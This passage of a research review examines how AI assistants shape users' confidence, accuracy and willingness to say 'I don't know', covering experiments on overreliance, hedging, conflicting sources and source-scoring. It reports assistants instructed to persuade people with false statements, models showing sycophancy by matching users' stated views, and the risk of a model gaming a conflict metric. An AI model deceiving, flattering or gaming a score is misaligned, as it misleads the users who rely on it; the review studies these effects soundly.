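In Study 2, 812 participants rated their confidence from 0 to 100 after each question. When no money was at stake, average confidence was 29.6 without AI and 75.9 with it, but the share of correct answers fell from 27.6% without AI to 10.0% with it. On average, people working alone were about as confident as they were accurate, while people with AI were overconfident by about 66 percentage points. The comparison is rough because the researchers asked how confident people felt, not for a probability, and the ratings could include questions that people had declined. But declined questions cannot explain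 much of the difference in confidence, because even if people had rated all of them zero, average confidence in the answers given without AI would have been only about 36.

Accuracy was similarly low in the later experiments. In the conditions of Studies 2 to 4 where no money was at stake, people answered 27.5% of the questions correctly without AI and 9.2% with it.

The extra errors in Study 3 had two sources. Without AI or payment, people withheld an answer on 32% of questions, got 28% right and got about 41% wrong. With AI, they withheld on 2%, got 10% right and got 88% wrong. Of the 47-percentage-point rise in errors, about 30 points came from questions on which people would otherwise have said "I don't know", and about 17 from questions they would otherwise have got right. Some people must therefore have used AI for more than filling gaps in their knowledge, and given up a correct answer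 they remembered, or could have worked out, for a wrong one.

Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that a fluent answer "lowers the threshold at which people decide they know enough". Their confidence data fit at least as well with the simpler explanation that the threshold stays the same and confidence rises above it. Someone who feels 76% sure will answer whether their threshold is 50% or 20%. To show that the threshold had moved, researchers would have to compare people with equal confidence and find that those with AI withheld answers less often. The published analysis compares only averages, and participants rated their confidence after answering, when committing to an answer could already have raised it. Marcoccia and colleagues leave open whether the effect comes from trust, fewer perceived downsides to committing, or the fluency of the text.

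### Money at stake and unrequested advice

In Studies 2 to 4, some participants earned 10 cents for each correct answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and earned nothing for withholding an answer, so the best criterion for answering was 50%.

In Study 2, the researchers explained the payments once, at the start, and payment made no significant difference to how often people withheld an answer. The rate went from 17% to 21% without AI and stayed between 1% and 2% with it. In Study 3, with 843 people, the researchers repeated the payment rule at every question and removed the confidence ratings, which might have encouraged guessing. Payment raised withholding from 32% to 41% without AI and from 2% to 8% with it.

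The researchers predicted that AI would weaken the effect of payment, but the two increases, 9 and 6 percentage points, did not differ significantly. They conclude that AI and payment act largely independently. That conclusion depends on measuring the change in percentage points. Payment multiplied the odds of withholding an answer by about 1.5 without AI and by about 5 with it, so people with AI could equally be described as more responsive to payment, though they withheld answers much less often to begin with.

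In Study 3, payment also made people consult the AI less, on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3. It raised accuracy with AI from 10% to 16% but made no difference to accuracy without AI.

The cost of answering too readily is easy to calculate, provided that "correct" means correct out of all six questions and not out of the answers a person chose to give. The published regressions indicate that it does. The accuracy analysis for Study 3 omits only one of the 843 participants. If the researchers had divided by the number of answers given, they would have had to omit everyone who withheld on all six questions, and a group that withheld 41% of the time would probably contain several such people. All remaining answers were therefore wrong, and the average payoff per question is 10 cents multiplied by the difference between the correct and wrong shares. For people with AI in Study 3, it is

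10 × (0.160 − 0.762) ≈ −6.0 cents

For people without AI, it is

10 × (0.269 − 0.324) ≈ −0.5 cents

The table applies the same calculation to all three experiments with payment.

| Study | AI advice | Correct | Withheld | Wrong | Average payoff per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | None | 33% | 21% | 46% | −1.2 cents |
| 2 | On request | 17% | 2% | 81% | −6.4 cents |
| 3 | None | 27% | 41% | 32% | −0.5 cents |
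| 3 | On request | 16% | 8% | 76% | −6.0 cents |
| 4 | None | 27% | 39% | 34% | −0.7 cents |
| 4 | Shown automatically | 14% | 7% | 79% | −6.4 cents |

Someone who said "I don't know" to every question would have broken even and done better than the average participant in any of these groups. People without AI were also slightly too willing to answer. In Study 3, about 45% of the answers they gave were right, just short of the 50% they needed to break even, compared with 17% for people with AI.

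Study 4, with 853 people, displayed unrequested advice beside every question, much as search engines display AI summaries. Without payment, withholding fell from 35% to 1%, and accuracy fell from 27% to 7%. A participant who copied every stored answer would have been right about 6% of the time, because only one of the 18, a green turtle, was on the researchers' list of acceptable answers.

Study 4 also shows that people can see an AI answer and still decline to answer. The advice was always on the screen, and payment still raised withholding from 1% to 7%. In Study 3, those who withheld might not have asked for advice.

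One sentence in the paper's results on this experiment wrongly states that payment improved accuracy specifically when AI advice was unavailable. In the reported figures, payment raised accuracy from 7% to 14% when AI advice was available, while accuracy without the advice was 27% whether or not participants were paid.

### Whether the result extends to better advice

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that the fall in withholding cannot be sensible delegation to a reliable tool, because the tool was unreliable. Its unreliability shows that delegating turned out badly, but less clearly that the decision to delegate was unreasonable. Participants never saw the model's name, and those who didn't remember a film had little way of discovering that the advice was wrong. If they had found outside the experiment that assistants usually get film trivia right, trusting this one was a reasonable mistake.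 The lost correct answers are harder to excuse, since some participants probably knew enough to be suspicious. The effect of payment also suggests that people had doubts but acted on them only when errors cost them money.

Better models would have given much better advice. In July 2026 the researchers put the same questions to ChatGPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. All three failed on the hardest question, which asks what vehicle Monica drives in the Italian comedy *Like a Cat on a Highway*, but they were often right on the others. Suppose an assistant answered five of the six correctly. A participant who copied every answer would have earned an average of 6.7 cents per question, so hardly ever saying "I don't know" would have been profitable. The skill that matters with a good assistant is recognising when it is wrong, since a participant who copied the five correct answers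 and said "I don't know" about Monica's vehicle would have earned 8.3 cents per question.

The experiments cannot show whether AI damages that skill, because all six questions have definite answers and measuring selective withholding also requires unanswerable ones. The researchers acknowledge that they did not test advice that was usually right. With a reliable assistant, people might withhold just as rarely, or they might start to notice the occasional odd answer.

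The researchers see no reason why the effect should depend on the subject, since any fluent, confident answer could produce it. But disputed questions also differ from film trivia in that people asking about a contested diet or policy often already have an opinion, and an assistant may describe the disagreement instead of giving a verdict. The film experiments are therefore most informative about users with no firm view who receive a single definite answer. They measure what people do while the advice is available, not whether people say "I don't know" less often once it is gone.

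### Following faulty answers to reasoning problems

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) tested an assistant that was sometimes right and sometimes wrong. Their three main experiments used seven problems adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, each with an intuitive but wrong answer. In a well-known problem of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents.

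The assistant was a version of GPT-4o with hidden instructions to give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation. In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult the assistant. Those with access consulted it on slightly more than half the problems. When they did, they followed correct answers 92.7% of the time and wrong answers 79.8% of the time.

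People solved 45.8% of the problems when working alone, 71.0% with an assistant ready to give the correct answer, and 31.5% with one ready to give the wrong answer. These figures include problems on which people never opened the chat, so they understate the effect of reading the advice.

Average confidence rose from 65.3% without AI to 77.0% with it. Since the advice was right about half the time, overall accuracy rose by roughly 5 points, to about 51%. People working alone were already overconfident by nearly 20 points, and access to AI increased this to about 26. The distortion was much smaller than in the film experiments, where the advice was almost always wrong.

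In a later experiment, Shaw and Nave asked participants how confident they were after each problem. More confident answers were more often right, but confidence did not differ significantly between problems with correct and faulty advice. The increase in confidence that came with AI did not indicate whether the advice was good.

Shaw and Nave call this pattern "cognitive surrender", meaning the adoption of an AI's output with little scrutiny. They distinguish it from deliberately offloading a task, as people do with a calculator. The distinction is hard to test with their data, because a person who checked an explanation carefully but was still fooled gives the same answer as one who never checked. The high rate of agreement with faulty advice establishes overreliance, which is following advice when it is wrong, but not how little thought people gave it. Shaw and Nave also accept that deferring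 to a better-performing system can be rational.

In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, participants with a higher need for closure were more likely to adopt the assistant's answer after consulting it (p = 0.036), though they did not consult it more often. This fits the idea that a confident answer satisfies the need for closure, but the result is only just significant and comes from one of many tests of individual differences in the paper.

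Shaw and Nave provide evidence that people follow wrong answers even from an assistant that is often right. The pattern persisted in their second experiment, which limited people to 30 seconds per problem. The limit reduced accuracy overall, but frequent users of the assistant still did far better with correct advice than with faulty advice. Shaw and Nave did not measure how often people withheld an answer, so their experiments cannot confirm that withholding nearly disappears.

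### Learning that an assistant is unreliable

People might recover their caution once they discover that an assistant makes mistakes. Shaw and Nave tested this in their third experiment, with 450 people. In half of the experiment, participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned after each problem whether they had been right. Among those who consulted the assistant, the share who rejected its faulty answers rose from 20.0% to 42.3% with payment and feedback. They also followed correct answers slightly more often, 92.2% of the time compared with 87.6%, so they had become more selective, not just more suspicious. Because payment and feedback came together, the experiment can't show which helped.

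*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) separated feedback from payment. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and facts, then discussed five of them with an assistant. The researchers told the assistant which answer to defend. In the first four conversations, it defended the correct answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the participant's group. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's original answer.

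In the first experiment, participants learned the correct answer after each conversation. In the last conversation, an assistant with a perfect record persuaded 95% of them, one with a mixed record persuaded 80%, and one that had been wrong all four times persuaded 61%. In a second experiment, without this feedback, the assistant's record made almost no difference, and the figures were 90%, 88% and 89%.

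Those last conversations were about the questions participants had been least sure of. In the experiment with feedback, average confidence on these questions rose from 21% to 76%, while accuracy went from 51% to 47%. Some of the rise in confidence would have happened anyway, because the researchers had selected these questions for their low ratings. Still, participants had good reason to be unsure at the start, and they became much more confident without becoming more accurate.

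A third experiment randomly assigned 420 students to receive feedback or not. To make persuasion harder, the last conversation was about a question that each student had answered correctly with high confidence (95% on average), and the assistant always argued for the wrong answer. With feedback, a previously helpful assistant persuaded 67% and a previously unhelpful one 21%. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, and the difference was not statistically significant.

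Some participants in the experiment received only a statement of the supposedly correct answer, with no conversation. This persuaded 17% overall, while conversation persuaded 42%. The result is consistent with the very large effect of short answers in the film experiments, because most people in those experiments had no firm answer of their own, whereas the students did. The comparison suggests that a bare answer is most persuasive when the user is already unsure, and that argument can persuade even people who are confident and right.

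Being unsure also made it harder to tell good arguments from bad ones. Jones and colleagues combined their experiments and estimated that when participants were 50% confident, an assistant defending a true answer had almost no advantage over one defending a false answer. At 90% confidence the advantage was about 17 percentage points, mainly because people who were confidently right resisted false arguments. Someone who has correctly suspended judgment may therefore be especially easy to persuade of either answer.

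Participants noticed some of the errors. In the experiment without feedback, they rated the always-wrong assistant as making more mistakes than the always-right one (4.0 versus 3.0 on a seven-point scale), yet they followed both equally. Trust also seems to start high and fall with evidence of error. In a fourth experiment, participants who received feedback adopted an AI's position 83% of the time and another person's 65% of the time, and they already adopted the AI's position more often in the first conversation.

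The researchers told the assistants in these experiments to persuade people, using false statements if necessary. An ordinary assistant that makes an unintentional mistake might admit it when challenged or show signs of guessing. The results are therefore better evidence about whether people can detect an assistant's poor record of accuracy than about how often everyday assistants mislead them.

People may not learn an assistant's true accuracy quickly, even with immediate feedback. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 people use a simulated assistant for three tasks of ten trials each. The assistant was right 30% of the time when checking grammar, 60% when planning trips and 90% when answering questions about images. On each trial, participants either answered for themselves or let the AI answer. They then saw the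 correct answer and estimated how likely the AI was to be right next time.

The researchers compared each change in that estimate with what Bayes' rule prescribes. Their model treats a person's starting belief as if it came from a number of earlier trials, n. After trial t, the correct change is

(outcome − current belief) ÷ (n + t)

where the outcome is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong. Suppose someone starts out 70% confident in the AI, with a belief as firm as if they had already seen nine trials. If the AI is wrong on the first trial, the estimate should change by (0 − 0.70) ÷ (9 + 1), a fall of 7 percentage points to 63%. The updating coefficient in the main analysis was 0.52, so a typical participant would fall by less than 4 points.

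The 0.52 estimate depends on knowing how firm each person's starting belief was. Biswas and colleagues inferred this by asking participants how they would revise their estimate after one correct or one incorrect answer. People may be bad at predicting their own reactions, and random error in those predictions would tend to push the coefficient towards zero. Other ways of handling inconsistent predictions gave coefficients between 0.47 and 0.49, but all of them relied at least partly on the same questions. People clearly learned in the right direction, but how slowly they learned is less certain.

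People's beliefs about the AI's accuracy strongly predicted whether they let it answer, so someone who overestimates an assistant and learns slowly will keep handing it questions as evidence against it accumulates. Among people with the same belief about the AI, those who felt more confident in their own ability handed over fewer questions.

None of these experiments shows whether feedback makes people willing to say "I don't know" again. Shaw and Nave counted people as overriding the assistant when they gave a different answer, Jones and colleagues made participants choose between two options, and Biswas and colleagues had participants either answer themselves or delegate. A person who learns to distrust an assistant might start withholding answers again, or might replace its guess with their own. The film experiments are the only ones here that measured whether people withheld an answer,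 and they did not test feedback.

Feedback is also scarcest on disputed questions, because nobody can tell the user when the conversation ends which side was right. People may then judge the assistant by its performance elsewhere. Biswas and colleagues found that a person who finished one task with 10 points more confidence in the AI began the next with about 3 points more, even though its accuracy differed between the two tasks. They treat any such carry-over as irrational, which seems too strict, since a system's competence at one task can be some evidence of its competence at another. But a user who has seen an assistant correct their grammar all week still has very little evidence about whether it can weigh two conflicting trials of a cold remedy.

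## How users respond when an assistant shows its doubts or conflicting sources

Users rarely learn whether an assistant was right about a disputed question, but the assistant could tell them how much to trust each answer. This works only if the model is more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones, its wording reflects that difference, and users act on the wording.

How much a hedge such as "I'm not sure" should matter depends on which answers carry it. Suppose an assistant is right 70% of the time, and hedges on 60% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones. The odds that an answer is right start at 7 to 3. For a hedged answer they become

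7/3 × 0.10/0.60 ≈ 0.39

which is a probability of 28%. For an answer without a hedge they become 7/3 × 0.90/0.40 = 5.25, or 84%. If the assistant hedged on half its answers at random, both probabilities would stay at 70%. The same goes for a standing notice that AI can make mistakes, because it appears under every answer.

To judge the effect of showing doubt, researchers need to know how often people accept right answers and how often they accept wrong ones. If the gap between these rates widens, people have become better at telling right answers from wrong ones, whereas an equal drop in both means they have become more hesitant.

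### Hedged answers and default answers

Sunnie Kim, Vera Liao and colleagues (2024) tested verbal hedges in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*. Their 404 participants answered medical questions, with or without responses from a fictional AI search engine. When the responses contained first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but...", participants trusted the system less, agreed with it less often and answered more accurately. An exploratory analysis suggested that they followed fewer of the system's wrong answers, though they still followed some. Impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but..." had weaker effects that were not statistically significant. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) cites this experiment as showing that hedges lower acceptance without improving accuracy, but Kim and Liao's own summary reports that accuracy improved.

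Most assistant answers contain no hedge, and people tend to overestimate their accuracy. *What large language models know and what people think they know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2025) compared people's confidence in a model's answers with the model's internal confidence, the probability it assigned to those answers. People who read the model's default explanations overestimated its accuracy. Longer explanations made them more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. When the researchers reworded the explanations to match the model's internal confidence, people's confidence came closer to the model's, and they got better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

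Both experiments suggest that hedges can make people more discriminating about which answers they trust. But the improvement Steyvers and colleagues found depended on the model's internal confidence being a useful guide to whether its answers were correct, which is not always the case.

### Whether the hedges fall on the errors

Poelitz and colleagues used a puzzle game to study how a model's doubt reaches the user. A person who can see a target pattern but not the pieces tells an AI partner which of 24 similar-looking pieces to place. An instruction like "the pink piece" may fit several. The uncertainty is about what the person means rather than about evidence, but every move is clearly right or wrong, so the researchers could check each step.

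When GPT-4.1 placed a piece, it assigned its choice an average probability of 97%, but only 53% of its placements were right. When the researchers separately asked it to spread its confidence over all the available pieces, it gave its chosen piece 55% on average, which is close to its real accuracy. But this confidence was a poor guide to which placements were wrong. In a randomly chosen pair of one right and one wrong placement, the right one had the higher confidence only about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

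When the researchers added pieces resembling the target, the accuracy of GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 fell by 12 to 25 percentage points at each step, but the models' stated uncertainty hardly rose. They often shifted their confidence from the right piece to a single look-alike when they should have split it between the two.

The models' responses also showed little of their uncertainty. GPT-4.1 responded to 3.5% of instructions with a request for clarification, GPT-5.5 to 6.2% and GPT-5 to 16.7%. The AI partner often just repeated the person's vague description.

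To see how users interpret such messages, the researchers showed 210 people recorded moves by GPT-4.1 and asked whether they would accept each one. Only about 36% of the moves were correct.

| What people saw | Accepted right moves | Accepted wrong moves | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original message | 79.0% | 78.3% | 0.7 |
| Message describing the chosen piece | 78.6% | 57.1% | 21.5 |
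| Description, with hedges on wrong moves only | 73.7% | 36.4% | 37.3 |
| Description, with hedges based on the model's confidence | 60.1% | 50.2% | 10.0 |
| Original message and a view of the board | 64.8% | 30.1% | 34.8 |

With the original messages, people could not tell right moves from wrong ones at all. A precise description of the piece expressed no doubt but helped considerably, because people could compare it with what they had asked for. Adding hedges to about half of the wrong moves and none of the right ones lowered acceptance of wrong moves by another 21 points. But the researchers needed the correct answers to place those hedges, so no real assistant could do the same.

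Hedges based on the model's own confidence worked much less well than perfectly placed hedges. Poelitz and colleagues conclude that they can do more harm than good, but harm should be measured against the same descriptions without hedges, and the loss of discrimination in that comparison was not statistically significant (p = 0.14).

The study was also a severe test of hedging, because the model's confidence was no better than chance at separating right moves from wrong ones. About 69% of the moves it hedged were wrong, compared with 64% of all moves. By the calculation at the start, such a hedge should barely have changed anyone's mind, yet people accepted only 49% of right moves that carried a hedge, compared with 87% of the same moves without one. They accepted 62% of wrong moves that the model failed to hedge, compared with 56% when it never hedged. People may have taken the absence of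 a hedge as reassurance, though that difference is small enough to be chance.

### Doubt about a word, a step or a whole answer

Some claims in a long answer are usually better supported than others, so a single confidence figure doesn't show which ones are doubtful. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) tested whether more detailed displays help. They gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with answers from GPT-4o-mini, four right and four wrong. One group saw only the answers. The other groups also saw either a confidence bar for the whole response, a diagram showing the doubt attached to each supporting or opposing argument, or red shading on the individual words the model had been less sure of.

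Shading words sounds precise but measures something odd. Models build words from fragments called tokens and assign each a probability. The researchers averaged the logarithms of these probabilities over a word and converted the result into an uncertainty score:

uncertainty = 1 − exp(average log probability)

If a word has three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, its uncertainty is about 0.29. But a model may split probability between "doctor" and "physician" when only the wording is uncertain, not the fact, or it may assign high probability to every word of a false statement. A reader who takes red to mean "possibly false" and white to mean "reliable" will be wrong in both cases.

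None of the displays made people better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Without a display, people agreed with right answers 83% of the time and wrong ones 52% of the time, a difference of 31 points. Shaded words raised both rates, to 89% and 57%, and left the difference at 31 points. The difference was 30 points with the argument diagram and 22 with the confidence bar, but the variation between groups was not significant. People's own accuracy didn't differ significantly either, ranging from 62% with the confidence bar to 66% with no display.

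The displays did make people less sure of their own answers. On a five-point scale, average confidence was 4.25 without a display, 4.09 with the confidence bar and 3.96 with the argument diagram. Accuracy did not improve, so the displays mostly made people more hesitant. That may have been appropriate, since a third of the answers were wrong and confidence was high with or without a display, but a five-point rating cannot show how far a person's confidence should have fallen.

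People shown the argument diagram checked less, searching the web on 25% of questions compared with 34% in the group without a display. They also clicked fewer links, although the paper's figures for links differ between analyses. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people treated the diagram as a substitute for outside evidence. One participant saw no need to check because the tool seemed to summarise all the key information. The diagram group's searches were better targeted, though, covering 34% of the questions the AI had got wrong and 16% of those it had got right. The confidence bar and the shaded words had no significant effect on how much people checked overall.

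The paper also suggests that the argument diagram increased confidence in the AI, but one set of its averages puts that confidence lowest in the diagram group, while another puts it highest. The effects may also not be due to the level of detail alone, because each level had a different visual design and a different way of estimating uncertainty. A plain list of arguments with percentages might have had different effects from a clickable diagram.

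### Labels, percentages and tone

Warnings in everyday apps are usually simpler, such as a label reading "low confidence". In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed each of 5,151 American AI users one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about gardening, physics or medication. Some answers were right and others wrong, and each came with one of several confidence or source indicators, or with none. The confidence indicators expressed high or low confidence through labels, percentages or words.

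The indicators had very small effects. On a scale from 1 to 5, people rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers at 3.77 and low-confidence answers at 3.62. In the percentage version, "high" meant 85% and "low" meant 30%, so anyone who took the numbers at face value should have rated the two very differently. The effect was about the same for right and wrong answers. The indicators could hardly have helped people tell these apart, because the researchers attached high and low confidence to both. The experiment therefore measures how strongly people react to a confidence label, but doesn't show how much a label that matched the answer's accuracy would help.

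Differences between types of indicator disappeared once participants learned whether the answer was right. Trust fell by an average of 0.57 points after a high-confidence indicator and 0.41 points after a low-confidence one, and confident errors reduced trust the most.

Eight interviews by the same researchers may explain why people react so weakly. Interviewees took a confidence figure to mean the chance that the answer was right, the proportion of it that was accurate, or how closely it followed its source. One thought high confidence meant that the system had already checked ("you double-checked, you verified"). Someone who reads 85% that way has no reason to look further, even though a probability of 85% implies about one error in seven.

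The experiment recorded only ratings, so it can't show whether indicators change how often people check sources. In a separate survey of 1,000 AI users, about 95% said they verified answers at least sometimes, though people may overstate how often they check. Looking for more information online was the most common method, and asking the AI about its confidence was among the least common.

An assistant can also sound sure or unsure without any label. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) varied both the tone and the detail of AI responses. The 304 participants rated factual claims and opinions from 0% to 100%, read an AI response, and rated them again. Responses used hedges, assertive phrases such as "undoubtedly", or neither, and gave either one fact and one citation or several of each plus statistics.

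Responses in the plain tone that chatbots use by default, with neither hedges nor assertive phrases, moved beliefs towards the AI's position by 15.6 points on average, compared with 13.2 for assertive responses and 10.6 for hedged ones. Added detail increased the shift by nearly 4 points in the statistical model.

The smaller belief changes after hedged responses are consistent with Bayes' rule if hedged claims are less reliable. But beliefs shifted away from the AI's position in 23% of cases after hedged responses, compared with about 18% after responses in either of the other tones. A hedged claim is normally still weak evidence for that claim, so it gives no reason to believe the opposite. Some of these shifts came from misunderstanding. In about 10% of all cases, participants misidentified which side the AI had taken, and they were then much more likely to move against it.

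The experiment cannot show whether hedges made people more discriminating, because the AI was always right about the factual claims, so extra caution could only slow people's learning. Wu and colleagues also wanted participants to take a side, so they didn't let them set the slider to 50%, even though a hedge might have persuaded some of them to leave a question open. Villavicencio and colleagues also made participants choose between two answers. Neither experiment can therefore show whether hedges would reverse the fall in "I don't know" answers that occurred when people had access to AI advice.

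### Answers that hide disagreement among their sources

On disputed questions, a model's confidence in its answer is often less informative than the state of the evidence. Many assistants search the web and base their answers on what they find, and a good answer should show when those pages disagree. *ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to test whether an answer does this.

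Their method uses a language model to divide an answer into single claims and compare each claim with every source document separately. A document can support a claim, contradict it or be irrelevant. Older methods of checking facts often pass a claim if any document supports it, and so miss documents that say the opposite. ConflictScore counts a claim as conflicted if at least one document supports it and at least one contradicts it. It then produces two scores, for which lower is better:

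count score = conflicted claims ÷ all claims

ratio score = average over all claims of contradicting documents ÷ (supporting + contradicting documents)

Suppose an assistant finds the two conflicting supplement studies and writes, "The supplement shortens colds. Most colds clear up within two weeks." One study supports the first claim and the other contradicts it, so that claim is conflicted, with a ratio of 1/2. If both studies support the second claim, its ratio is 0. The answer then has a count score of 0.5 and a ratio score of 0.25. If the assistant instead writes that one trial found shorter colds and the other did not, each study supports part of the sentence. Partial support counts as support, so the sentence scores 0 on both measures.

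The method correctly identified whether the documents conflicted for about 93% of a collection of 2,293 claims. The researchers examined 50 of its errors and found that 28 were mistakes or outdated answers in the original data.

Liu and colleagues then gave three models conflicting documents on 100 contested topics and asked for short reports. With no special instructions, just over half of the claims in the reports were conflicted. Telling the models to hedge and consider all perspectives helped very little. GPT-5.4 Mini's count score fell from 0.513 to 0.504, and to 0.502 with a longer set of rules. With the same rules, Qwen3-32B did slightly worse than with no instructions, scoring 0.558 instead of 0.539. These are small models, so larger ones might follow such instructions better.

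The scoring may exaggerate the failure. If a report says in one sentence that a study found shorter colds and in the next that another found no benefit, the method may treat these as two claims, each contradicted by the other study. A reader would probably find the pair balanced. Liu and colleagues suggest that detailed instructions to attribute every finding could have produced more such sentences.

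A poor answer can also get a perfect score, because the method gives all documents equal weight. An answer that says only "the studies disagree" scores a perfect 0 even if a large trial favours the supplement and only a small one opposes it. An assistant optimised for this score alone could learn to present a fringe website and a careful review as equally credible.

Information about conflicts did help models correct themselves. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered 84.9% of questions correctly using search results, and 89.0% after the researchers told it which of its claims were conflicted and had it answer again. It scored 86.8% when simply told to pay attention to the evidence. On questions with detected conflicts, the second attempt corrected 37 of 50 wrong answers and made 5 of 171 right answers wrong. Another model first answered correctly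 that only importing and selling chewing gum are illegal in Singapore, then changed its answer because several official-looking pages contradicted it.

### Explanations, links and contradictions

ConflictScore evaluates answers without involving users. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on how people respond to evidence in an answer. Each of 308 participants got eight hard factual questions, with answers from a fictional assistant that was right half the time. The answers came with an explanation, three links to real and relevant sources, both, or neither. The last column of the table averages participants' accuracy over right and wrong AI answers.

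| What came with the answer | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Participants' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

When the AI gave no explanation, participants followed its wrong answers more often than its right ones because the researchers had chosen questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong. Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers. Links alone increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones. But participants still accepted about two-thirds of the wrong answers that came with links, and links made them more confident even when the AI was wrong (5.43 with links and 4.92 without, on a seven-point scale).

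The best format depends on how accurate the assistant is. If it were right 90% of the time and people responded at the same rates, they would get about 69% of questions right with links alone and 74% with links and explanations. People shown only links are less often misled by the assistant's errors, but they also remain unpersuaded by many of its right answers.

Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked a link, and people clicked in only about a quarter of the cases where links were available. When the AI was wrong, those who clicked got 37% of the questions right, compared with 24% for those who didn't. Clicking wasn't randomly assigned, so those who clicked may have been more careful or already suspicious. The study also tested links under favourable conditions, because the researchers had found these sources to be mostly accurate. Links that don't support the answer might only make it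 seem more credible.

Some explanations contradicted themselves. One stated that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but the populations it gave, 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, put the share at about half. People agreed with 70% of wrong answers that had inconsistent explanations, 83% of those with consistent ones, and 73% of those with no explanation. An inconsistent explanation was therefore about as persuasive as none. This analysis covers only three questions, and no right answer had an inconsistent explanation, so Kim and colleagues could not tell whether people had identified the error or just trusted a messy answer less.

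On disputed topics, an answer that describes contradictory studies may be entirely right, unlike one that contradicts itself. In experiments by Zhu and colleagues, readers who saw two bloggers give different estimates trusted both of them less. Users might penalise an honest summary of conflicting evidence in the same way. Testing this would require right answers that report real disagreement as well as wrong ones that contradict themselves.

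### Chatting and searching about debated topics

Chatbots usually combine material for their users, who would have to find the disagreement themselves in a traditional search. Yu, Karatoprak Ersen and their colleagues expected chatbot users to learn fewer new arguments than search engine users and to reason less well about their own position. They randomly assigned 194 participants to research a debate, such as whether students should wear school uniforms, with either a search engine or a chatbot running GPT-5 mini. The two groups did not differ significantly on either measure.

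In online and laboratory experiments with 10,462 participants, Melumad and Yun found that people who learned about a topic from AI summaries came away with shallower knowledge than people who used web search. The AI summary readers also wrote sparser and less original advice on the topic. The effect remained when the summaries came with web links. This is less surprising given that few of Kim and colleagues' participants opened any links.

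Statistical power could account for much of the difference. With n people in each of two groups, the smallest difference that a study has an 80% chance of detecting is roughly

2.8 × √(2/n)

in standard deviations, using the usual 5% significance level. If Yu and Karatoprak Ersen's participants were split evenly, with 97 in each group, that is about 0.40. If chatting really reduced learning by 0.2 standard deviations, the study would have had only about a 29% chance of finding it. Melumad and Yun's total covers several experiments, so no single comparison used all 10,462 people, but even one with 1,500 participants could have detected a difference of about 0.14. A small disadvantage for chatbots is therefore compatible with both sets of results. Failing to find a difference with 194 people is not evidence that the tools are equally good.

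The tasks also differed. People already know many of the arguments about school uniforms, so they had less to learn from either tool. Melumad and Yun used practical subjects, such as how to plant a vegetable garden, on which a beginner has more to learn. Their participants wrote advice for someone else, which may reveal shallow knowledge better than a list of arguments does. Yu and Karatoprak Ersen's chatbot users also spent longer with their tool than the search group did, which may have offset some disadvantage of reading summaries.

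Melumad and Yun attribute their result to the work that search requires, since people have to find and combine sources themselves instead of reading a finished summary. On a disputed topic, that work is also how readers discover that the sources disagree. Whether chatbot users discover this depends on how much of the disagreement the answers include, and neither comparison examined that. Yu and Karatoprak Ersen recorded the chatbot conversations and the search group's clicks, so researchers could apply ConflictScore to the chatbot's answers, using the pages the search group opened as the source documents.

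## How agreement from an assistant affects users' confidence

An assistant may also leave out disagreement because of what the user already believes. Sycophancy is an assistant's tendency to agree with or flatter the user regardless of the evidence, and ordinary models show it without being told to. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave GPT-5.4-mini two-choice questions on philosophy, politics and language research, each with a user's view attached. The model's answers matched the user's view 72% to 80% of the time, compared with the roughly 50% expected if it had ignored that view.

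An assistant's agreement could raise users' confidence by making them feel clever or by changing which evidence they see. Most of the research suggests the choice of evidence matters more.

### Examples chosen to fit a guess

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, show how selected evidence can mislead even someone who reasons correctly and has no wish to be proved right. Suppose a user is trying to discover a rule and tells the assistant their guess, h*. The assistant replies with an example, d₁. By Bayes' rule, the user's belief in any possible rule h then becomes

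p(h | d₀, d₁) ∝ p(d₁ | h) × p(h | d₀)

where d₀ is what the user had seen before, p(h | d₀) is their earlier belief in h, and p(d₁ | h) is the probability of the new example if h is true. The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", because the beliefs in all possible rules must add up to 100%.

This calculation assumes that the assistant drew the example at random from everything the true rule allows. A sycophantic assistant instead draws it from the examples that fit h*. A user who doesn't know this will treat the example as independent support for h*.

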